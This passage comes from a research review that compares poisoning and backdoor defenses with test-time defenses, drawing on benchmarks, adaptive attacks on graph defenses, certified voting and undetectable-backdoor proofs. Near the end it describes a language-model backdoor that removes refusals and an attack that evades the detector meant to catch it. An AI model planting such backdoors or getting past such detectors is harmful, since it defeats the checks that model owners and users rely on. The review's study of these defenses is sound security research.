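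Abad and colleagues are also inconsistent about how often designers test against adaptive attackers. Their introduction states that backdoor defenses are "almost never tested against adaptive attackers", but they also report that about 58% of the papers they surveyed consider such an attacker (55% of the 133 papers from AI conferences and 67% of the 48 from security conferences). Perhaps many papers consider an adaptive attacker without testing against a strong one, but Abad and colleagues don't explain the difference.

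Computing time probably didn't prevent an adaptive study. Abad and colleagues report that 2,798 successful runs, covering fourteen of the defenses, took more than 170 days of computation. That is about an hour and a half per run, or 200 runs per defense. An attacker could learn a lot from 200 attempts, even if some took longer than average. But someone would have to understand all fourteen defenses well enough to design those attempts, whereas ready-made attacks can run on all of them with little change.

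*BackdoorBench* has the same limitation on an even larger scale. Wu and colleagues ran 12 existing attacks against 16 defenses, varying the amount of poison, the network and the dataset, for a total of 11,492 combinations. They summarize a result with a single score:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

Δ_ASR is how much the defense lowers the attack success rate, and Δ_ACC is how much it lowers accuracy. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to zero but also cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% scores 0.6, so a defense can ruin the model and still score slightly above 0.5.

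With a 5% poisoning rate and one common network, most defenses removed the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. The two early filters, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, did poorly on every dataset. The Blended attack, from 2017, was hard to stop on all four datasets. These results are more favorable to the defenses than those Abad and colleagues report, partly because none of the four datasets is as large as ImageNet-1K. However, the tests used attacks that many of the defenses' designers already knew about.

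Defenses can fail without an adaptive attack, even when their own assumptions hold. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) examined Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, three methods that inspect finished models. The study used small, fixed triggers of the kind these methods are supposed to detect and changed only ordinary conditions, such as the task or the network.

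Their result for Neural Cleanse needs no experiment. The method reconstructs the smallest trigger it can find for each label, measures the sizes t of these triggers, and flags the model if the smallest is an outlier:

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|\min(t)-\mathrm{med}(t)|}{1.4826\cdot \mathrm{med}\big(|t-\mathrm{med}(t)|\big)}$$

An index above 2 means the model probably has a backdoor. With only two labels, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it. The distances cancel, and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. Neural Cleanse therefore never flags a classifier that distinguishes only stop signs from speed-limit signs, whatever backdoor it contains.

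Qiu and colleagues also found that ABS missed a backdoor that worked nearly 100% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the data. ABS can reasonably be added to the list of broken poisoning defenses, which already included Neural Cleanse. MNTD is a less clear case. It did well on its designers' measure, which covers many models together, but it could not reliably classify individual models, and its results depended heavily on its settings.

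No study re-evaluating backdoor defenses as a group seems to have appeared in 2026 either. In September, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) still cited *BackdoorBench* and the survey by Abad and colleagues as the systematic evaluations in the field. Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defenses against a single new attack rather than fitting an attack to each defense. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) is also about attacks, specifically on models that predict numbers. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues studied a different threat, in which an attacker who already has a language model's weights retrains it to be harmful. They surveyed fifteen defenses, tested six, and found that most of the resistance they measured did not last when the attacker trained for longer.

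### Seven defenses attacked both ways

The best comparison of the two kinds of defense comes from *graph neural networks*, which classify items using each item's features and the links between items. In a collection of scientific papers, for example, each paper is a node, each citation is a link (or edge), and the model predicts a paper's subject from its words and the papers it is linked to. An attacker can add false links or delete real ones.

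Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 defenses into categories by method and chose seven to attack, generally one from each category, favoring highly cited papers with public code. They chose these before running any experiments and reported every result. They attacked each defense both during training and at test time, with attacks tailored to it.

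Let A be the table of links, with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let X be the nodes' features. The attacker looks for an altered table Ã that differs from A in at most a fixed number of links:

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{with }\theta\text{ trained on}\quad\begin{cases}A & \text{(test-time attack)}\\ \tilde A & \text{(poisoning)}\end{cases}$$

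Φ(A) is the set of tables within the limit. The only difference between the two problems is which table the owner trains on.

A link is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change it slightly, as with a pixel. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around this by giving every possible change a probability, stored in a table P. They ran projected gradient descent on P, then drew 100 sets of changes from the resulting probabilities and kept the most damaging one. For poisoning, each step follows the gradient through the whole of training:

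$$P\leftarrow P+\alpha\,\nabla_P\,L\big(f_{\text{train}(A+P)}(A+P,X),y\big)$$

This calculation is infeasible for image classifiers with millions of weights and 100,000 training steps. It is practical here because the main graph has only 2,485 nodes and 5,069 links, and training is short. Most experiments take a few hours on an older graphics card, although two of the defenses need several days.

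Some defenses were quick to break. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, so an attacker can choose links that it won't delete. Mujkanovic and colleagues had a first working attack in about half an hour.

SVD-GCN took three days. It replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, which removes most false links. The simplification also makes the gradient unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that the strongest patterns depend mainly on a few nodes, so false links to those nodes tend to survive. For the gradient, they replaced the simplification S with

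$$S(A+\delta A)\approx S(A)+\delta A\circ W$$

where δA is the attacker's changes and W weights each possible link by how well it would survive. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. As with BPDA, the attacker uses the substitute only to find the attack.

Attacking ProGNN, which learns a corrected version of the graph during training, raised a problem specific to poisoning. Changes to the graph that worked on one trained copy failed unless the model's owner trained with the same random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies with different seeds and attacking a randomly chosen one at each step. They also left out a slow part of the defense while making the poison and started their search for effective changes from a successful attack on an undefended network.

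They calculated the area between two lines so that they could compare defenses without choosing a single limit on the number of changed links. One line shows the model's accuracy as the attacker changes more links, and the other shows the accuracy of a simple network that ignores links. A score of 0 means that the model does no better than the simple network, and 1 is perfect. The table shows scores on the Cora ML dataset for attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy. The "borrowed" attack was made for an undefended network, and the "fitted" attack was made for the defense being tested.

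| Model | Poisoning, borrowed | Poisoning, fitted | Test-time, borrowed | Test-time, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | | 0.12 | | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

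Every defense seems to help against the borrowed attack in both settings. Fitting the attack to the defense removes most of that benefit. Averaged over the seven defenses, the score falls by about 44% for poisoning and 43% for test-time attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues report an average drop of 40% across a wider set of tests that includes attacks on single nodes. In this field, testing with borrowed attacks overstated both kinds of robustness by almost the same amount.

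Under the fitted attacks, most defenses scored about the same as no defense. Only GRAND scored higher than the undefended network against poisoning, and only by 0.01. The true margin is a little larger, because poison made for ProGNN reduced the undefended network's score to 0.10. Against test-time attacks, Soft-Median-GDC had a clearer advantage, scoring 0.29 compared with 0.21 for the undefended network. SVD-GCN did much worse than the undefended network. Its accuracy fell to 24% when the attacker poisoned 2.5% of the links and to 9% when the attacker changed 5% of them at test time.

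Several defenses did badly with their designers' settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that made each defense more robust without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Abad and colleagues had used the defaults. If a defense still fails after its attackers have tuned it to be more robust, poor testing is much less likely to be the reason.

The comparison has limits. The poisoned graph stays in place after training, so the model also uses the false links to make predictions. This gives a poisoning attacker the benefit of a test-time attack as well, whereas someone who poisons an image classifier usually has to leave the test images alone or add only a trigger. For attacks on single nodes, which resemble targeted poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues designed the changes to fool an already trained model and then reused them as poison. This is a weaker test than following the gradient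 through training. The study also didn't include any backdoor attacks.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* also left out adversarial training, an important kind of defense, because attacking it would have taken too much computation, even with small graphs. The longer 2023 version explains that an adaptive poisoning attack on adversarial training would have to follow the gradient through many attacks within each training run.

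The graph study also helps show which of the 2018 conditions matter. A common flaw makes it easier to re-evaluate defenses as a group, but a tester can manage without one if the defenses are similar enough to run in the same experiment. The seven defenses in the graph study all protected the same kind of model, worked on the same small datasets, and faced the same limit on changed links. They had no single flaw in common, and the attack on SVD-GCN, for example, did very little to the other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues succeeded by fitting attacks one at a time and reusing techniques where they could. For backdoor defenses, model-repair methods would be a natural place to start a group re-evaluation, since they are numerous and all turn one finished model into another.

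All seven graph defenses proved less robust than their designers had reported. The designers had tested six of them against poisoning, and Jaccard-GCN only against test-time attacks. Adding these six and ABS raises the number of broken poisoning defenses under the strict rule from 11 to 18, not counting the side results. The test-time list should then include graph defenses too, and the four that their designers had tested against test-time attacks bring it from 39 to 43. The gap narrows only from 28 to 25, but a single group study supplied six of the 18 broken poisoning defenses.

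## Whether poisoning defenses are sturdier

The resources attacks require, disputes over threat models, weak incentives and the lack of a large group study could keep the list of broken poisoning defenses short even if most of the defenses are weak. But the list would also be short if the defenses were good. Poisoning defenders have some advantages that test-time defenders lack. The graph study found the two kinds of defense about equally weak, but it covered only one small field.

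### The advantage of moving last

A test-time attacker acts after the owner has finished the model, and can study any defense before choosing an input. A poisoning attacker has to act before the owner trains the model, and can't change the poisoned images once the owner has collected them. The owner can still choose how to train, and may use a method invented after the attacker made the poison.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which this advantage was decisive. The attackers are people who want privacy, and the defender is a company that collects their photos to train a face-recognition model. Before posting photos of themselves, people alter the images slightly with a free tool, hoping that a model trained on them won't recognize their faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two such tools, LowKey and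 Fawkes. Fawkes had been downloaded more than 500,000 times.

Each experiment tested whether a model could identify a celebrity in unaltered photos after all of that person's training photos had been altered. A standard model got 55% to 77% of these unaltered photos wrong, compared with 8% for photos of people who had not used a photo-altering tool.

The company can respond by running the same public tool on other people's photos and training its model to represent the altered and unaltered versions similarly. This reduced the model's error on users of such tools to its error on the average person. This is easier than adversarial training because the model only has to withstand changes that users have already made, not new ones designed against it.

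The company can also wait for a model that the tool doesn't fool. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model it was designed around. The April 2021 update produced a 100% error rate on its new target model but failed against MagFace, a method published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a face-recognition model based on CLIP, which came out the same month as LowKey. Switching to a newer tool doesn't protect photos already online. When half of a person's photos carried the first Fawkes version's alteration and half carried the second's, even the model that the second version targeted had an error rate of only 6%.

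Other poisoning attackers have an easier task than people who alter their photos to protect their privacy. Because a face changes slowly, those people have to fool every model that anyone trains for years, while a backdoor attacker may need to fool only one model for a few weeks. By the time a better defense appears, the poisoned model may already be deployed, and the attacker can use the backdoor until the owner repairs or replaces the model. People protecting their privacy also have to alter nearly all their pictures, since a single unaltered one greatly weakens the protection, whereas Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor with 150 mislabeled images out of 50,000.

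A model owner applies a defense after the poison is released, but if the defense is published, an attacker can design the poison to beat it beforehand. Researchers trying to break a defense do the same. Moving last may therefore help owners against real attacks, but it gives a published defense little protection from researchers. The main effect on researchers is that they have to retrain a model to find out whether the poison worked.

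### Guarantees from voting

Some poisoning defenses come with proofs. The most popular kind trains many classifiers on separate portions of the data and takes a vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a version that works with deep networks. Its proof holds however the attacker changes an image or its label, as long as the number of training examples added or removed stays within a limit.

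Suppose 250 classifiers look at a photograph of a stop sign. Of these, 150 vote "stop", 60 vote "speed limit" and 40 vote for other signs. Adding one poisoned image to the training set changes one portion of the data, and so affects one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. The lead is 90, so 45 poisoned images could at worst produce a tie at 105 votes each. If the rule for breaking ties favors "stop", the answer is safe against 45 poisoned images. If it favors "speed limit", the answer is safe against 44. In general, the vote tolerates

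$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. Here n_c is the number of votes for the winning label c, n_{c'} is the number for another label, and the term in square brackets adds 1 when the other label would win a tie. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered image may land in a different portion. The stop sign is therefore safe against 22 altered images.

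The proof holds only if training meets two conditions. First, an image's portion must depend only on the image itself, because otherwise adding one image could move others into different portions. Levine and Feizi therefore assign images by the sum of their pixel values. Second, the same portion must always produce the same classifier, so they sort the images and fix the random seeds.

The table gives the number of additions or removals for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and provably safe.

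| Images | Classifiers | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More classifiers allow a larger lead, but each one learns from fewer images. On CIFAR-10, a single classifier was right 56% of the time when the training set was split into 50 portions and 23% of the time when it was split into 1,000. The best CIFAR-10 guarantee covers nine added images in a training set of 50,000, or 0.018%, while designers of ordinary defenses usually test with 1% or 5% of the set poisoned. The owner also loses a lot of accuracy, since the undefended network in the *Sleeper Agent* experiments was right 92% of the time. The vote may withstand more poison than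 the proof covers, but nobody can rely on that without testing it.

The guarantees are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use the labels only for its own portion. With 1,000 classifiers, Levine and Feizi's method tolerated 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by dropping the assumption that one flipped label can change a classifier's vote. Its method calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand, using a theory that treats very wide networks as a simpler kind of model. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, 10 classifiers tolerated up to 26.5% more flips than 1,000 did.

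Large improvements in defenses against general poisoning may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, training classifiers on different portions of the data and taking their majority vote achieves robustness within a constant factor of the best possible, provided each classifier learns as much as possible from its portion.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool the model without any poisoning, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The proof only shows that a few poisoned images can't change the answer for a given photograph. If classifiers trained on clean data already mistake a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit sign, the vote will make the same mistake.

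Test-time defenses had certificates before poisoning defenses did, so certificates can't explain the gap in published breaks. Levine and Feizi adapted their poisoning defense from a test-time defense that can guarantee its answer for the median ImageNet photograph when an attacker changes up to 16 pixels. Rose and Oprea (2026) write in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that *randomized smoothing*, the leading approach to certification, arose in response to the weaknesses of uncertified test-time defenses. Randomized smoothing averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. For poisoning, the "input" is the whole training set, so the owner trains many models on random samples or noisy copies of the data. Rose and Oprea's framework covers altered training data and altered test inputs in a single guarantee.

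Certified poisoning defenses also seem to be rare. Judging by titles, only one of the backdoor-defense papers that Abad and colleagues list for NeurIPS 2023 presents a certified method.

### Attacks that fail without a defense

Poisoning attacks often fail even when there is no defense. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced four well-known attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting, but only 51% when the victim used the usual training algorithm and data augmentation, and 7% when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. Convex polytope, a related attack that surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisoned images, fell from 88% to 19% with the usual training algorithm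 and augmentation.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. The attacker may change 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, by at most 8 out of 255 levels per pixel. The victim model trains from scratch, and the results are averages over three kinds of network.

| Attack | Success near its original conditions | Success in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
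| Feature collision | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | Not reproduced | 26.0% |

The comparison puts the first two attacks and the hidden-trigger backdoor at a disadvantage, because their original experiments adapted an already trained network. Even so, ordinary training seems to stop many attacks without any defense, so a defense that only has to stop the rest might well succeed.

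But a defense can also look strong because the attacks tested against it are weak. In this benchmark, the hidden-trigger backdoor would succeed only 2.7% of the time with no defense at all. Schwarzschild and colleagues described attacks that adapt to avoid defenses as relatively unexplored, so the low success rates reflect what people had tried by 2021. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) replies that existing attacks still succeed in many scenarios and that someone may develop stronger adaptive ones.

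Most backdoor defenses are also tested on attacks that change the labels, which work very reliably, rather than on the fragile attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested, where the poison looks clean and has correct labels. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran five label-changing attacks on undefended networks with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time. Even a clean-label backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time when they poisoned a quarter of one class, or 2.5% of the data. Unreliable attacks therefore can't explain why a defense against these backdoors remains unbroken.

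The choice of target matters as much as the training conditions. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 photographs of airplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but few of the 900 had a success rate near that. About 59% worked in all eight training runs, and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

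Xu and colleagues use clean training alone to predict how hard a target will be to poison. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each and checked after every epoch whether the network labeled the target correctly. The target's score is the share of these 4,000 checks that the networks got right. Among airplane targets, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 photographs with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The score separates the extremes better than it ranks ordinary targets, since its correlation with success over 200 random airplanes was only −0.14. It failed on Tiny ImageNet, where attacks in one test succeeded 66% of the time on the highest-scoring photographs and 25% on the lowest-scoring ones, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Xu and colleagues blame the small number of training images per class.

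They recommend judging attacks by the hardest targets, and by that measure targeted poisoning looks less dangerous than its average success rate implies. For a defense, though, the worst case is the easiest target. An attacker who wants a particular photograph misclassified may fail, but one who can choose will pick a photograph on which the attack nearly always works. A designer who tests a defense on ten targets that happen to be hard will also see a low attack success rate and may credit the defense for it.

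### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Theoretical work also gives a reason to doubt that defenses can be sturdy in general. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, without the bank finding out.

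Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a signature checker to the model. If some minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, form a valid signature for the rest of it, the checker overrides the model's answer. Someone without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This holds for any model, assuming secure signatures exist. However, a bank that examined the model's inner workings might notice the checker.

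The second construction withstands even that, but covers only some simple networks. One of them computes

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors g_i and the shifts b_i are random, and training sets only the weights w_i. The firm draws the g_i from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern, so adding a secret key to x moves every cosine by about half a period. Each cosine then changes sign, so the sum does too, and the answer flips. The firm can use exactly the training data and algorithm the bank specified. Even if the bank sees all the weights and training data, it can't efficiently tell this network from an honest one unless it can solve certain high-dimensional lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

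Fine-tuning may also fail to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but has a zero gradient for every loss function, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of each input can still neutralize a backdoor, as long as the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. But the owner has to guess how large that change is, and too much noise ruins the model's answers.

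These results concern an attacker who trains the model or at least supplies its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through data alone would probably be detectable, and cited the success of Spectral Signatures. Qi and colleagues later evaded Spectral Signatures by altering only the data, so its success is weaker evidence than it seemed in early 2022. They still found traces of the poison when they knew where to look.

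The proofs therefore rule out a universal method for inspecting models from untrusted suppliers, but they leave open whether a filter can protect an owner who trains the model. They don't break any additional defenses. They also aren't evidence that test-time defenses are sturdier, because the same construction can turn a model that resists adversarial examples into an indistinguishable one in which every input has an adversarial example nearby.

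### What happened when outsiders attacked

The conditional break rate, the share of seriously attacked defenses that failed, is more direct evidence. Researchers sometimes take it as established that this rate is high for poisoning defenses. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, for instance, write that uncertified defenses against label flipping have often failed under adaptive attacks, but two of the three papers they cite are the 2017 and 2018 studies of test-time defenses.

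The table covers studies that tailored attacks to other researchers' defenses. It counts each of Koh and colleagues' filters separately, and it includes graph defenses only if their designers had tested them against the same kind of attack.

| Study | Year | Attack | Defenses attacked | Defenses that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2017 | Test-time | 10 | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | Test-time | 9 | 7 |
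| Tramèr and colleagues | 2020 | Test-time | 13 | 13 |
| Croce and colleagues | 2022 | Test-time | 9 | 9 |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2022 | Test-time, on graphs | 4 | 4 |
| Koh and colleagues | 2018 | Poisoning of linear models | 5 | 5 |
| Qi and colleagues | 2022 | Backdoor | 4 | 4 |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues | 2022 | Poisoning of graphs | 6 | 6 |
| Wen and colleagues | 2023 | Indiscriminate poisoning | 1 | 1 |
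| Tan and Shokri | 2019 | Backdoor, attacker trains the model | 3 | 3 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2019 | Poisoning by 20% of clients | 4 | 4 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2024 | Backdoor, trigger altered after repair | 8 | 8 |

The poisoning defenses that outsiders attacked were no sturdier than the test-time ones. The test-time studies broke 43 of 45 defenses. The four poisoning studies in which the attacker only altered data broke all 16 they tested. Including the three poisoning studies with disputed threat models brings the total to 31 of 31, though a few defenses appear in more than one study.

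It is much less certain that other poisoning defenses would do as badly. If the 16 defenses had been picked independently at random, 16 failures would suggest a true break rate of at least 83%. But Qi and colleagues' four targets all relied on the same assumption, and Koh and colleagues used closely related attacks on all five filters. If each of the four studies counts as one trial, the results are compatible with a true break rate as low as 47%.

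Attackers also choose defenses they expect to break, as Qi and colleagues did. The fairest samples come from the 2018 study, which covered defenses from one conference, and the graph study, which chose its list of defenses in advance.

Unpublished failures could distort the poisoning rate more than the test-time rate because it is based on fewer defenses. If researchers had attacked 16 other poisoning defenses without success and not published the results, the true rate among attacked defenses would be 50%. It would take 41 such failures to lower the test-time rate to 50%. A failed poisoning attack may also be less likely to be published, since the attacker can't easily tell whether the defense was strong or the poison was bad.

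### Defenses that pass their designers' own tests

The table would look very different if it included tests by the designers. One example is ASD, a defense that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2023. It divides the training images into a "clean" pool, whose labels it uses, and a "polluted" pool, from which the network learns without labels. The clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, and ASD then adds the images that the network fits best. This leaves out some clean images that are difficult to fit. To find them, ASD trains a copy of the network on all the data for one epoch. The loss on poisoned images drops quickly, while the loss on difficult clean images hardly changes, so ASD adds the images whose loss falls least.

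ASD reduced the average success rate of six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 1.1% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gao and colleagues then designed an attack on ASD's last step. They trained a clean network and used its gradients to find a trigger that would make the loss on poisoned images fall no faster than on clean ones. This attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defense and 1.4% of the time with ASD.

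This is better evidence than a test with borrowed attacks alone, but Gao and colleagues suggest that the trigger probably failed because they had optimized it on an ordinary clean network and it did not transfer to one trained with ASD. If so, the fault lies in the attack, and an outsider would fix that first, perhaps by optimizing the trigger on networks trained with ASD, as Geiping and colleagues did with their own defense.

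Other results in the same paper suggest that an attacker could target the clean pool instead. When four of the trusted starting images were secretly poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded at least 98.9% of the time, although ASD had stopped them when only three were poisoned. Enlarging the clean pool too quickly also let in poison and made the defense fail. An attacker who could get enough poison into the pool early, by making it easy to fit without looking suspicious, might never need to fool the last step. We don't know whether this is possible, but someone trying to break ASD would have a strong reason to find out.

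Designers have less reason than outside researchers to keep attacking a defense after one attack fails, and most of the test-time defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. Backdoor defenses are still tested this way. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* follows Gao and colleagues' assumptions about the attacker and again optimizes a trigger on a substitute network.

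### Partial failures

Break rates also depend on how people score partial failures. Designers of test-time defenses usually claim a specific accuracy under a specific attack limit, so scoring is fairly easy. Some of the poisoning results in the table are harder to score. Wen and colleagues attacked a general belief that included no numerical claim, and all eight of Zhu and colleagues' targets count as failures even though the altered triggers often fooled clean models too.

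Designers can break their own defense in testing and discount the result. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a way to detect triggers that make a language model answer harmful requests. The defense combines the user's input with a harmful test request, called a probe. If the model stops refusing the probe, the input probably contains a trigger. In one adaptive test, the attacker knew the probe and trained the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger was present. The detector rated a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one only 42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls this attack unrealistic because there are endless possible probes and the attacker can't know which one the defender uses.

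That reply is reasonable if each owner picks a secret probe and can replace it after a leak, since Kerckhoffs' principle allows that kind of secret. It fails if owners copy the probe from the published code, or if an attacker can train the model to refuse so many probes that the attacker doesn't need to know which one the owner uses.
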